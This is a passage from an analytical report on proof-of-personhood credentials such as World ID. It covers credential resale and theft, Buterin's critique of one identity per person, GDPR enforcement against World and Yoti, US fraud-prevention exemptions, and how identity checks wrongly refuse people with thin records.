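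The Zoom product compares three pictures: a signed image from the person's Orb visit, a new selfie with a liveness check, and the video frame that others on the call see. Because all three must match, a deepfake like the one in the Hong Kong transfer case would have trouble passing. The check doesn't analyse sound, so it wouldn't detect a cloned voice dubbed over a genuine face. It also goes beyond personhood, because it is meant to confirm that the caller is the particular person the others expect.

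On 18 October 2026 World launched a package for banks, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calls its first push into a specific industry. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that the package combines the World ID app, the Zoom check and AgentKit, a tool for AI agents, and that World made the Zoom check generally available at the same time. At launch, World had not confirmed any bank as a customer. The package can't replace a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and World Foundation told the regulators that its kind of proof may only supplement identity verification.

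### Credentials for sale

A person can enrol honestly and then sell the credential, and the buyer's proofs will still be valid. In May 2023 cryptocurrency news sites reported that traders in China were buying verified World accounts for about $30 or less, many from people in Cambodia and Kenya. The company behind World acknowledged that some people had signed up and passed their accounts to someone else. In August 2024 Singapore's police warned residents against selling their accounts, and the next month the government said that seven people were under investigation over services for buying and selling them.

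World gives people cryptocurrency when they scan their eyes. Some enrol for the money and have no use for the credential, so even a small offer may persuade them to sell it. The Next Web's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale as proof-of-human demand accelerates* reports that regulators in several countries have taken action against the project, partly over such incentives in lower-income communities.

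Idena shows how far this trade can go in a small system. In *Compressed to 0*, Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman studied its public ledger up to 2022 and found that a small number of "puppeteers" controlled a large share of the accounts. Some paid people to sit the simultaneous test but kept the keys to those people's accounts. Real humans were solving the puzzles, as intended, but the limit of one account per person no longer spread control among many people.

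Coercion can produce the same result without payment. A trafficker could take a victim to an Orb and have them enrol with the trafficker's phone. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists the covert acquisition of World IDs among the ways hostile states might attack the system. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees suggested a video call at enrolment in which staff ask questions and have the applicant show the whole room. That might expose a coercer in the room, but not one who made threats beforehand.

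Requiring a face check at each use makes a credential harder to sell, because the buyer's face won't match. The seller can still be paid to do the checks. If each check took a minute, an operation that needed 100,000 checks a day would have to pay for about 1,700 hours of work daily. That would hinder anyone running huge numbers of accounts, but a fraudster who needs one convincing account would pay little. Face checks also undo some of the privacy that personhood credentials promise, since an anonymous person has to keep showing their face to a camera.

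### Theft and recovery

A thief who takes Amina's phone and can unlock it can pass as human everywhere until someone cancels her credential. Biometric systems have an advantage here because a second scan can match her to her old entry. In April 2026, World added ways to replace a key and recover an account.

Recovering an account is harder with vouching. Ide and Sharma describe BrightID users who could only open a new account because they hadn't nominated contacts to help them recover the old one, which defeats the limit of one account per person. At the time of their study, the World app relied on a backup to the user's Google Drive, and Ide and Sharma expected some people to get this wrong.

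Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out in 2023 that letting people recover their credentials can discourage sales. A buyer can't be sure that a credential will keep working if the seller can return to an Orb, enrol again and cancel it. But a coercer can also take a victim back to an Orb to enrol again.

### What limits on use can still do

Adler and colleagues argue that credentials can still curb abuse if some are sold or stolen, because attackers will find it difficult to get many and a website can limit how much anyone does with each one. If a forum allows ten posts a day per credential, an attacker who wants to publish a million posts a day needs 100,000 credentials. At the 2023 price of about $30 each, they would cost $3 million, if that many people were willing to sell. Without the limit, the attacker might need only a few thousand throwaway email addresses.

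The limit works because an attacker needs more people to get more credentials. Faster computers don't help, as they would against a CAPTCHA, and buying many credentials would probably push up their price. Credentials are therefore much better at stopping floods of spam or ticket bots than a single fraud, which takes only one purchased credential.

The price of a credential deters an attacker less when there are many targets. A 2025 study by Cambridge University researchers put the average price of passing a text-message check for a fake account at about $0.26 for an American phone number, so a $30 credential costs about as much as 115 such checks. But an attacker can use one credential to open an account at every website that accepts it, and using it at 1,000 websites would bring the cost down to three cents per account.

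Unlinkability makes bought credentials hard to notice, because neither the websites nor the issuer can tell that the same "person" is active on every site. A system that tracked holders could spot a credential in use in two countries at once, but that tracking is the surveillance Adler and colleagues want to avoid. A compromise is to make credentials expire, which would force attackers to keep buying new ones but would also make honest people renew theirs.

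### One person with many agents

A proof of personhood can confirm that a human holds the credential, but not that a human is typing. If the holder lets an AI agent use her phone, the proofs look the same as when she uses it herself.

World now encourages people to delegate their proof of personhood to AI agents openly. NoCash's *World launches tool to verify humans behind AI shopping agents* (2026) describes AgentKit, released in March, which lets an agent use a verified person's World ID to show a shop that it acts for a real person. Okta, which sells login systems, plans a product called Human Principal that would let services limit the agent traffic from each person. World intends to supply one of the proofs of personhood for it.

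For many services this is enough, because it stops people from multiplying their share by running more software. If a concert allows four tickets per person, Amina gets four whether she sends one agent or fifty. A software company that offers one free trial per person loses nothing if her agent signs up for her.

Proof of personhood isn't enough where people want a human on the other end. A dating site can confirm that an account has a verified owner even if an AI agent writes every message to the owner's 200 matches. A survey can allow one response per person and still receive 10,000 responses written by language models. World's tool for the software company Vercel pauses an automated process until a person verifies that they are human and records that someone did, but the record can't show whether that person read what they were approving.

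### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Buterin supports proof of personhood, but in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), he worried that outsiders can't confirm what is inside an Orb. Even if the software worked perfectly, a manufacturer could use a hidden back door to create any number of fake identities.

An Orb that added a thousand invented people might be hard to spot, because World had 1,600 active Orbs and 12.5 million verified people in May 2025, or about 7,800 per Orb. Buterin concluded that no method was good enough alone. He hoped that biometrics could help proof-of-personhood systems get started and that social connections would matter more in the long run.

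In his 2025 essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, he accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve many privacy problems but objects to limiting each person to one credential. People often protect themselves by keeping several accounts at one service, such as a public Instagram profile and a private one for friends, or a named account and one for talking about an illness. If each person can have only one credential and a service allows one account per credential, they have to choose between these accounts. Service-specific pseudonyms don't help Amina, because they separate her activity across different services and her problem is within one.

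He also argued that cryptography can't protect people from being made to reveal their secrets. The American government had recently told student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. An applicant can keep quiet about an ordinary anonymous account. But if a phone calculates a code for each service from one secret, an official who obtained the secret could calculate the same codes and check which services the applicant had accounts with. World says its new version uses single-use codes, but it doesn't explain in its announcement whether they would withstand this kind of demand.

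Buterin would prefer several issuers, none of them close to universal. He opposes unlimited identities, which would let anyone flood a vote, and identities sold at a fixed price, which would let the rich do so. He suggests that getting *N* identities should ideally cost about *N*². If one costs $1 of effort, two would cost $4 and 1,000 would cost $1 million, compared with $1,000 at a fixed price. An ordinary person could then afford a second identity, but a troll farm couldn't afford the large number it would need. Having several issuers would roughly approximate this, since a person might get one credential each from a passport, an iris scan and a circle of friends, but further ones would be much harder to find.

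A person with one credential could still have several accounts on the same service. A forum could allow three per person by having the phone add the number 1, 2 or 3 to the secret and the service's name before it calculates the code. The three codes would look unrelated, but the forum's operator would still know that nobody had a fourth account. The mathematics is simple, but the operator has to choose to allow this, and companies that sell advertising or hand out free trials usually prefer one account per customer. A law could require services to allow several, though nobody seems to have proposed such a law.

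Another reply is that the limit on accounts per person is only as strong as the weakest issuer. If a forum accepts credentials from several issuers, an attacker can buy every credential from whichever is easiest to cheat. The forum could trust each issuer differently, for example by giving credentials from weaker issuers lower posting limits, but then it has to judge the issuers. Buterin accepts the looser limit in order to keep pseudonyms. That seems right for a forum, where a handful of accounts per person does little damage whether the person is a spammer or a sincere user. It would be a poor choice for an election or a cash payment, where a second identity means a second vote or a second share.

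Adler and colleagues, like Buterin, want several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single institution has too much power. They disagree mostly about whether that variety would last. A website saves effort by accepting only the most common credential, which gives people a reason to get that one and makes it even more common. World's latest version lets other developers create credentials on its system. This adds variety in what a credential proves, but everyone still depends on World's technology.

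### What people say they want

Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, almost all from the United States and Europe, for about an hour and a half each in October 2024. The participants watched a video about personhood credentials, discussed six situations in which they might use one, and sketched designs. Few had used such a credential before. Most were under 35 and 65% had a background in technology, so the results don't represent the public.

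Governments were the most trusted issuers in all six situations, followed by nonprofit organisations, with unsupervised private companies last. Some people accepted a private issuer for social media, and one said that a government credential there would add another layer of surveillance. A person might therefore want a state credential for a bank and one from another issuer for a forum, which fits the argument for having several issuers.

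Participants also differed over which data a credential should rely on. They generally favoured government ID, except for credentials used on social media and AI chatbots. Several thought a face more sensitive than a fingerprint because street cameras can recognise faces. One considered the iris the most secure of the three. Another, who had heard of World ID, preferred to stay with email because she knew what data an email provider kept. A participant on the American west coast thought it impractical to travel to an Orb.

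The people who expected to benefit from proof of personhood were those already losing out to bots. A woman who earned money from online studies suspected that automated accounts were taking her places, and a gamer was tired of playing against bots.

When asked how to stop people from selling or sharing credentials, participants proposed repeated face or fingerprint checks, expiry after 30 days to a year, and blocks on use from unfamiliar places. They also wanted credentials to store as little about them as possible. Expiry serves both goals reasonably well, but repeated face checks would require the system to keep something to compare each new face with, and location blocks would require it to detect where people are when they log in.

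## What data protection law allows

Ide and Sharma's interviewees wanted credentials to store as little about them as possible, and European law already makes that a general duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

Regulators have used the GDPR to stop or delay companies that scan eyes and faces. The law also covers profiling through fraud scores and device histories, which most people never notice. If regulators restrict scanning much more than this kind of profiling, a verifier that wants to avoid legal trouble will choose profiling, even where it is worse for users.

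### The European rules

An organisation needs a legal ground for handling personal data. A verifier will usually rely on the person's consent, on a law that obliges it to check, or on its "legitimate interest". The last ground applies only if the verifier needs the data for that interest and the person's interests do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary. A shop can therefore score visitors for fraud without asking them first. A visitor may object, but the shop can carry on if it has compelling reasons.

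The rules for biometric data are much stricter. The GDPR defines it as data about someone's body or behaviour, produced by technical processing, that allows or confirms their unique identification. It forbids using this data to identify people unless an exception applies. Fraud prevention alone isn't an exception, and a private company usually has to rely on explicit consent, which people must be free to refuse and can later withdraw.

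The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A broker that sells fraud scores to European banks may therefore face the same limits, even though the banks make the final decision.

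An Austrian woman was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling makes it harder for a company like Revolut to tell a refused customer that it can't share details of its fraud checks.

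These limits have gaps. Being refused an account on a website probably doesn't affect someone seriously enough for the rule to apply. The preamble also lets national and EU laws authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud.

### Why Bavaria ordered World to erase iris codes

World's European subsidiary is in Bavaria, so the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, leads oversight of the project for the whole EU. It first looked into World in late 2022 because of press coverage and opened an investigation in April 2023. When World launched its cryptocurrency that July, BayLDA knew of no complaint from anyone in Europe.

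The case depended on how World divided its use of each iris code. When a newcomer visited an Orb, World relied on her consent to compare her code with everyone else's. It then kept her code to compare with those of later newcomers, relying on its legitimate interest in stopping people from enrolling twice. She could withdraw her consent only between ticking a box in the app and standing in front of the Orb, which might be a few minutes or a few days.

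World argued that the codes weren't personal data because it didn't know whose they were. It also said it wasn't identifying anyone, only checking that each person signing up was human and new. BayLDA rejected both arguments. In law, an organisation identifies a person if it picks her out from other people, even without knowing her name. European regulators' guidance gives the example of a shop that recognises returning customers by their faces to show them tailored advertising. World searched its whole database to find out whether a particular person was in it, so it needed explicit consent to keep the codes, which it had never requested.

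BayLDA then considered legitimate interest separately, and its reasoning could also apply to fraud profiling. It gave great weight to the sensitivity of an iris code, which a person can neither change nor lie about. Using an iris code removes the protection people have when they can lie, for example by giving a false phone number under pressure or, as German law allows job applicants, by answering falsely when an employer asks about pregnancy.

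It also found that World didn't need to keep everyone's codes permanently, because storing them for a limited time would stop most people from enrolling repeatedly for the money. When a user asked for deletion, World could check whether any connected service had banned her, and keep the code only if one had. Keeping every code placed all users "under general suspicion".

This proposal would weaken the limit of one credential per person. Someone whom no service had banned could use up a free trial, delete her code, enrol again and take another trial. World had warned that a system based on consent would defeat the purpose of World ID, and on this point its concern has some merit. BayLDA thought that few people would enrol repeatedly for a coin worth about $2, which may be optimistic. DL News' *Sam Altman's World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations* describes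 groups in Berlin that paid refugees and homeless people to be scanned and took the coins. One group may have earned nearly $700,000 in two months. Each recruit could enrol only once, but organised groups could profit further from a system that let recruits enrol again.

A scheme is lawful only if no milder method works as well. BayLDA left open whether websites could protect themselves just as well with CAPTCHAs or AI-based countermeasures, which may handle personal data only at the moment of access. But many of the systems that have replaced CAPTCHAs profile users' behaviour. A regulator may still consider such a system milder than an Orb, even if it collects data on people for years, because it doesn't require an iris scan.

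The authority reprimanded World for storing the codes unprotected until May 2024. It assessed the danger over about 80 years because an 18-year-old who enrolled now might live until about 2100. In that time, criminals might break into the database, or a government might change the law and demand it.

BayLDA's orders of December 2024 came in pairs, one set for whole iris codes and one for the pieces into which World had begun to split them. World had to:

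- erase the data that it had collected since July 2023 without valid consent to keep it;
- get explicit consent from then on, or stop;
- let users have their data erased.

World would owe €440,000 in penalty payments if it ignored every order, and BayLDA reserved the right to add fines. BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) adds that the findings bind World throughout Europe and that BayLDA would handle complaints about scanning children in separate proceedings.

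### The appeal

World appealed to a court in Ansbach the same month. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, so World can keep scanning and doesn't yet have to erase anything. In mid-2025 BayLDA's president, Michael Will, told DL News that he expected the first hearing in about a year. The court does not seem to have ruled by December 2026.

World says it had already deleted the whole iris codes in May 2024. In Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity objects that the decision rests on abandoned practices. But BayLDA had also considered the split codes. Two companies held the pieces, but both had to follow World's instructions and stored their pieces on Amazon's servers. BayLDA concluded that World could easily have recombined the pieces, so they were still personal data.

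World has since given pieces to outside organisations, including the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Will told DL News that the data would be anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, if nobody could ever hold all the pieces and this was "really enforceable". He planned to have scientists check. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in an unrelated case that coded data isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't link it to anyone, which may help World.

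Privacy advocates at epicenter.works weren't reassured, and in October 2025 their *Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“* (2025) asked Austria's regulator to consider emergency measures against World. But the Bavarian case seems to have improved World's design before any court ruled on the case. BayLDA criticised the unprotected storage in December 2023, and World stopped it five months later.

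### Spain's warning to World and fine for Yoti

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, acted faster than Bavaria's and suspended World's data collection in March 2024 under an emergency power. According to the law firm Letslaw, the National Court upheld the suspension, and in June the company made a binding commitment to stay inactive.

In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the Spanish regulator, AEPD, that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. It had published the Orb's design, moved people's biometric data to their own phones and split the codes among several parties. Spanish users would get subscriptions and local offers instead of cryptocurrency. On 13 February AEPD replied with a formal warning. The regulator can issue one when planned processing might break the law, without proving that it would.

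In its warning, the regulator said that the iris code appeared to be biometric data even when split. Tools for Humanity had to show that the processing was necessary and proportionate, and to consider whether a method without biometrics would work equally well. The regulator doubted that people had full control of the data kept on their phones, because they could reach it only through the company's app. In the company's published policies, it had also found no legal ground for using biometric data.

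The warning didn't prohibit the launch, according to PPC Land, but Tools for Humanity postponed it anyway. The company may find the question about alternatives hard to answer, because most websites only need to keep out large numbers of fake accounts, and a weaker method might be enough for that. It could respond that government documents and vouching have weaknesses and that nothing else works as well.

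The Spanish case against Yoti, a British company whose app lets people prove their identity or age, concerned a much more ordinary check. The app stores a template of the user's face. When she changes her PIN or recovers her account, it takes a new scan and compares the two. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, explains how the AEPD arrived at a fine of €950,000 in March 2026:

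| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Using biometric data without a valid legal ground | €500,000 |
| Getting consent to research through a box that was already ticked | €200,000 |
| Keeping data longer than its purposes required | €250,000 |

Yoti argued that it was only confirming that users were who they claimed to be, which it didn't consider identification. The AEPD replied that a stored template compared with a later scan is specially protected data, even if the scan is compared with no other template. It treated the involvement of minors as an aggravating factor, since many people who have to prove their age are under 18.

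On 3 September Yoti announced that it would withdraw the app from Spanish app stores a week later, while it appealed to the National Court. Yoti said that complying would mean removing the app's core biometric protections. People who already have the app can keep using it but won't receive updates. Burt's *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security* (2026) also reports that the withdrawal will last until the court decides the appeal.

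Security and data minimisation conflict here. Without the face template, a thief with someone's phone might find it easier to take over their account. But Yoti could perhaps let users choose between the face scan and another way to recover an account, which would make consent to the scan more meaningful. Under a guide to biometric door controls that the AEPD published on 3 December 2026, employers can similarly rely on workers' consent only if they offer a real alternative without biometrics, at no cost or penalty to those who choose it.

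The fine for keeping data too long also covered data other than faces. Yoti had stored locations derived from users' IP addresses for five years and images of suspected fake documents for up to two years. Fraud teams everywhere keep such data, so the GDPR does reach routine fraud prevention when a regulator looks closely, though in this case the regulator looked because of the face data.

### Rulings against World elsewhere

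Regulators and courts outside Europe have mostly objected to the way World got people's consent, or to the amount of data it took:

- **Hong Kong.** In May 2024 the Privacy Commissioner ordered World to stop scanning. She found the collection of face and iris images excessive, partly because the staff beside each Orb could already see whether a visitor was human. But the staff couldn't see whether the visitor had enrolled before.
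- **Kenya.** In May 2025 the High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data that it had collected there. It found that World had induced people to consent by offering cryptocurrency and had not properly assessed the risks.
- **Brazil.** In January 2025 the data protection authority banned World from paying people for iris scans, because the money could sway people in need.
- **Colombia.** In October 2025 the consumer and data protection regulator ordered World to close its operation and erase the sensitive data it held.

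These cases give little guidance on verification that offers no reward. A bank doesn't pay customers to be profiled and often gives them no separate choice about it, so it avoids the accusation that money influenced them. Whether customers could refuse is still a question, but under European law banks seldom rely on their consent.

### Payment monitoring

Since 2019, EU rules have required banks to look for unauthorised or fraudulent payments by comparing each one with what is typical for the customer. The planned Payment Services Regulation, which still awaits a vote in the European Parliament, would extend this duty to the recipient's bank.

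A company that profiles people on the basis of its own legitimate interest must weigh that interest against theirs, and the people profiled can object. When a law requires the monitoring, lawmakers have already done that weighing, and the right to object does not apply.

| Check | Likely legal ground | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| An iris or face template kept to recognise her | Explicit consent | Refuse, or withdraw consent later |
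| A website's background fraud score | Legitimate interest | Object, though the site may refuse |
| A bank's monitoring of payments | Legal obligation | Ask for a copy or a correction, but not opt out |

The contrast is partly reasonable, because if customers could opt out of payment monitoring, thieves would opt out on their victims' behalf. The planned regulation also sets a deadline for deleting the data, while World's original database had none. But banks will find it legally simpler to check that customers are genuine by studying years of their payments than by keeping templates of their faces.

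### When regulators have acted against profiling

European regulators have also acted against less visible forms of verification. PPC Land reports that the AEPD fined the business information company Informa D&B €1.8 million, nearly twice Yoti's fine, for processing personal data without a valid legal ground. In October 2025 the Dutch regulator fined the Dutch arm of the credit agency Experian €2.7 million for collecting data on people's debts and payments, partly from phone and energy companies, without properly informing those people. Experian stopped its credit reports in the Netherlands and promised to delete the database, going further than World has in Germany.

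Checks that run in the background of websites to detect bots have also led to fines. EU law generally requires consent before a website reads information from a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. In 2023 the French regulator fined Cityscoot, a scooter rental firm, €125,000, partly for using Google's reCAPTCHA without consent.

European law applies to profiling. But these cases were about missing notices, legal grounds and consent, and a company can often supply these without giving up the profile. Yoti believed it couldn't comply and keep its product, but a shop that shows a banner and gets consent for reCAPTCHA will usually go on scoring its visitors.

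### American exemptions for fraud prevention

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. It has separate laws for particular kinds of data and a growing number of state laws, many of which exempt the institutions that verify people most often.

Illinois has the strictest biometric law in the United States. Since 2008 it has required companies to get written consent before they collect face or iris scans, and people can sue companies that don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. But the law exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, so it doesn't require a bank to get consent before scanning a customer's face.

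The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lets customers stop a bank from sharing their details with unrelated companies, except for certain purposes such as preventing fraud, so they can't use it to stop the bank from sending information to a fraud database. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people stronger rights, such as seeing and disputing their records, when companies use those records to decide on credit, insurance or jobs. Companies that sell identity checks usually say their products aren't credit reports, which keeps the checks outside these protections.

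In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, proposed a rule to close part of this gap. It would have treated many data brokers as credit reporting agencies. Names, addresses and Social Security numbers from credit files would have counted as credit reports, so brokers could have sold them only for purposes the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows. Industry groups objected that this would hamper fraud prevention. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after the change of administration.

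California went further than the federal government. Under its Delete Act of 2023, a resident can ask every registered data broker to delete her information with a single request. The state opened the request system to the public in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day.

The law exempts data covered by the federal credit reporting and financial privacy acts. A broker may also keep what it reasonably needs to detect and resist fraud, but only for those purposes. This exception is sensible, because fraudsters could otherwise have their own records deleted. But it makes it far easier for a Californian to remove herself from marketing lists than from the files that banks use to check who she is. The ban on using anti-fraud data for marketing is a useful safeguard against function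 creep, though outsiders will find it hard to check that brokers obey it.

### Toward proofs that reveal little, or toward profiling?

European law restrains visible biometric schemes more than it restrains fraud profiling. The difference is larger in American law, which directly exempts fraud prevention and financial firms. In Europe, the difference arises partly because the GDPR gives biometric data special protection and partly because regulators are more likely to notice visible schemes. An Orb in a shopping centre attracts journalists, but a fraud score doesn't, and people who don't know about the score won't complain.

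Regulators with heavy caseloads have little time to look for violations themselves, so they will investigate what people bring to them. *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, says the authority received nearly 10,000 submissions in 2025, 61% more than the year before. That was about 230 for each of its 43 staff posts. Michael Will, the authority's president, attributes some of the rise to AI tools that advise people to file a complaint.

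The law on behavioural profiles is unsettled, and the difference could narrow. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behaviour, so a bank that stores a profile of how a customer types and later compares her typing with it may be doing what Yoti did with faces. If the National Court upholds the AEPD's reasoning, regulators could demand explicit consent for such profiles. In its defence, a bank could cite BayLDA's view that behavioural data is far less reliable than an iris code for identifying people, but that defence weakens as the profile becomes more accurate.

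The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 that could reduce surveillance in some ways and increase it in others. One would allow biometric checks without explicit consent when they are necessary to confirm a person's identity and the data, or the means of using it, stays under that person's sole control. This would favour designs that keep a face template on the user's phone. Much would depend on the meaning of "sole control", as Spain's doubts about World's app show. Another change would make it easier for companies to justify fully automated decisions as necessary for a contract, which would favour risk scores. BayLDA still described the package as proposals in March 2026.

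The law behind the EU digital identity wallet is the clearest legal push toward proofs that reveal little about a person. From about the end of 2027, banks and several other kinds of business will have to accept the wallet from customers who want to use it. The law doesn't require these businesses to stop monitoring customers, so they could still record the typing of someone who proves her identity with the wallet.

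Data minimisation should push verifiers to collect less once personhood credentials are widely available, because a website that only needs to know that a visitor is human will then struggle to justify collecting anything more. Until then, the website can argue that no less intrusive method works as well. At present the law mainly discourages verifiers from building large databases of eye and face scans. It does much less to discourage profiling, which is already in use and which the law sometimes requires.

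## People who cannot pass the checks

Profiles and record checks work best on people who have left a lot of data. Automated checks may reject people with too little documented history to confirm who they are. If verifiers trust pictures less and records more, they will turn away more of these people.

### Who has a thin record

An 18-year-old has had little time to build up a financial history. A recent migrant may have twenty years of rent and loan records, but they are held in another country. People who use cash and have never borrowed appear in few commercial databases, and a homeless person may have no current address to match against records.

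A woman who has left a violent partner may have a new phone and number and keep her address out of every database she can. Her former partner knows her old addresses, her birth date and perhaps her passwords, so he may find it easier than she does to pass an identity check in her name.

A name change can split a person's credit history in two. Credit agencies hold "fragment files", which contain part of someone's history that the agency hasn't matched to the main file. If someone changes their name after marrying or changing gender, the file under the new name may cover only a few months.

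Government policy can also leave people without records. *Trump Administration Plans to Force Millions More Seniors and People With Disabilities*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning American think tank, describes an automatic process that gave Social Security numbers to immigrants with permission to work. It served 2.9 million people in a year, including new citizens updating their status, before the government suspended it in 2025. These people must now visit an office, and until they have a number, there is little for an American record check to find.

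The best-known estimate of how many American adults have no credit record, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2015, was 25.9 million, or 11%, at the end of 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) cut that to 13.5 million, or 5.8%, because the bureau's original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. By December 2020 the number had fallen to 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults.

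Most of the people affected by the correction still had short or old credit histories. In 2020, 9.8% of adults had a credit file too sparse or out of date to score. Together with those who had no file, they made up about one adult in eight, or 32 million people. Far fewer people would probably fail an identity check based on records, because it doesn't need a credit score and data brokers also consult phone, property and vehicle records.

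People in poorer countries often have no identity document to show. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births were never registered. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have an ID, and in Niger the rate is about 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. About 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so they can't easily use checks that depend on a phone number.

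### Why most flagged people are genuine

Suppose a million people apply for a benefit and 1% of them are frauds. The agency's software catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 3% of genuine applicants, so it flags 9,500 frauds and 29,700 genuine people. About three in four of those flagged are genuine, even though the software is fairly accurate, because genuine applicants outnumber frauds by 99 to 1.

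Now suppose that a tenth of the genuine applicants have thin records, and that the software wrongly flags 9% of that group. A flagged applicant can ask for a review, in which staff look at more evidence. Suppose the review clears 90% of genuine people with ordinary records, who can easily send other evidence, but only half of those with thin records. It also clears 5% of the frauds.

| Applicants | Number | Flagged | Still refused after review |
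|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Genuine, ordinary record | 891,000 | 26,730 | 2,673 |
| Genuine, thin record | 99,000 | 8,910 | 4,455 |

People with thin records are 10% of genuine applicants, 25% of the genuine people flagged and about 63% of the genuine people refused after review. The review helps both groups, but it helps people with ordinary records more, because the lack of evidence that gets people with thin records flagged also makes their flags harder to clear.

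These rates are invented, and real ones can be worse. As forgeries improve, verifiers are also tempted to make their checks stricter. In the tests by Das and colleagues, detectors strict enough to stop 99% of forged cards rejected most genuine ones.

### How often selfie checks refuse genuine people

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a test by the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it recruited 3,991 people to try remote checks that government agencies might use. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie on their own phone, once for each of five commercial systems, in random order. Participants were not told whether they had passed. The paper uses animal names in place of the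 vendors' real names.

| System | Genuine people refused | Groups outside the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% (±4.5) | None |
| Badger | 14.3% (±7.9) | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% (±4.9) | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% (±5.5) | Black participants and people with darker skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% (±8.2) | None |

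Even the best system refused about one genuine person in ten. At that rate, the agency in the example would flag about 104,000 genuine applicants, or 11 for every fraud it caught.

The researchers called a system equitable if every group's rate fell within the margin of error around the average. This is a lenient test, since Badger could have refused 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. The study had only 576 participants with the darkest skin tones, and three more systems refused them at rates close to the upper limit. A larger sample might have found a difference in those systems too.

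People were refused for blurred photographs and expired licences as well as failed face matches, and Fatima and colleagues hadn't yet separated these causes. They also left out people who gave up partway. Those people were probably less comfortable with the technology, so the true rates may be higher. The study didn't report how many frauds each system caught, so a system that refused many people may have been stricter or just worse.

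### Social Security's phone checks

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced that people could no longer claim benefits or change their bank details by phone, and would have to prove their identity online or at an office. WBHM's *New Social Security rules will create hurdles for millions of seniors* reports that more than four in ten retirees applied by phone, and that about six million older people would face a 45-mile trip.

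The agency soon relented and accepted claims by phone, but it held each one for three days while software looked for signs of fraud. GovExec's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) describes an internal document on the results. The software flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and only two claims were likely to be fraudulent. Processing of retirement claims slowed by 25%. If every claim waited the full three days, there were about 165,000 days of waiting for each likely fraud. The agency dropped the hold the same month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

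From April, however, callers who wanted to change their bank details needed an eight-digit PIN that was valid for three hours and available only through an online account. Biometric Update's *Social Security Admin eases phone ID verification rules, but confusion persists* explains that a person had to upload a photo ID and take a selfie to get such an account. The agency argued that criminals could too easily learn the answers to its old security questions, a problem that predates AI forgery. CBPP expected the rule to cause 1.9 million extra office visits a year.

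In July the agency planned to require the PIN for four more routine tasks: changing an address, checking a claim, and getting a tax form or a letter confirming benefits. It estimated that this would send 3.4 million more people to its offices each year. Together with the visits for bank details, this would have raised office visits 17% above the previous year's total while the agency was cutting staff. After complaints, it said the PIN would be optional for these tasks (Nextgov/FCW, *SSA to make planned ID checks for additional phone transactions ‘entirely optional’*, 2025). But its instructions to staff still required the PIN for changes to bank details, with narrow exceptions for people in "dire need".

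The agency imposed the hold before its data showed how little fraud there was in phone claims. It estimated in advance how many office visits the July plan would cause, but backed down only after people complained.

### Fingerprints at India's ration shops

India gives subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. In 2016 and 2017 the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove who they were with a fingerprint, which a machine checked against Aadhaar, the national identity system. The government introduced the requirement earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others, and *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) uses this difference in timing to measure its effect.

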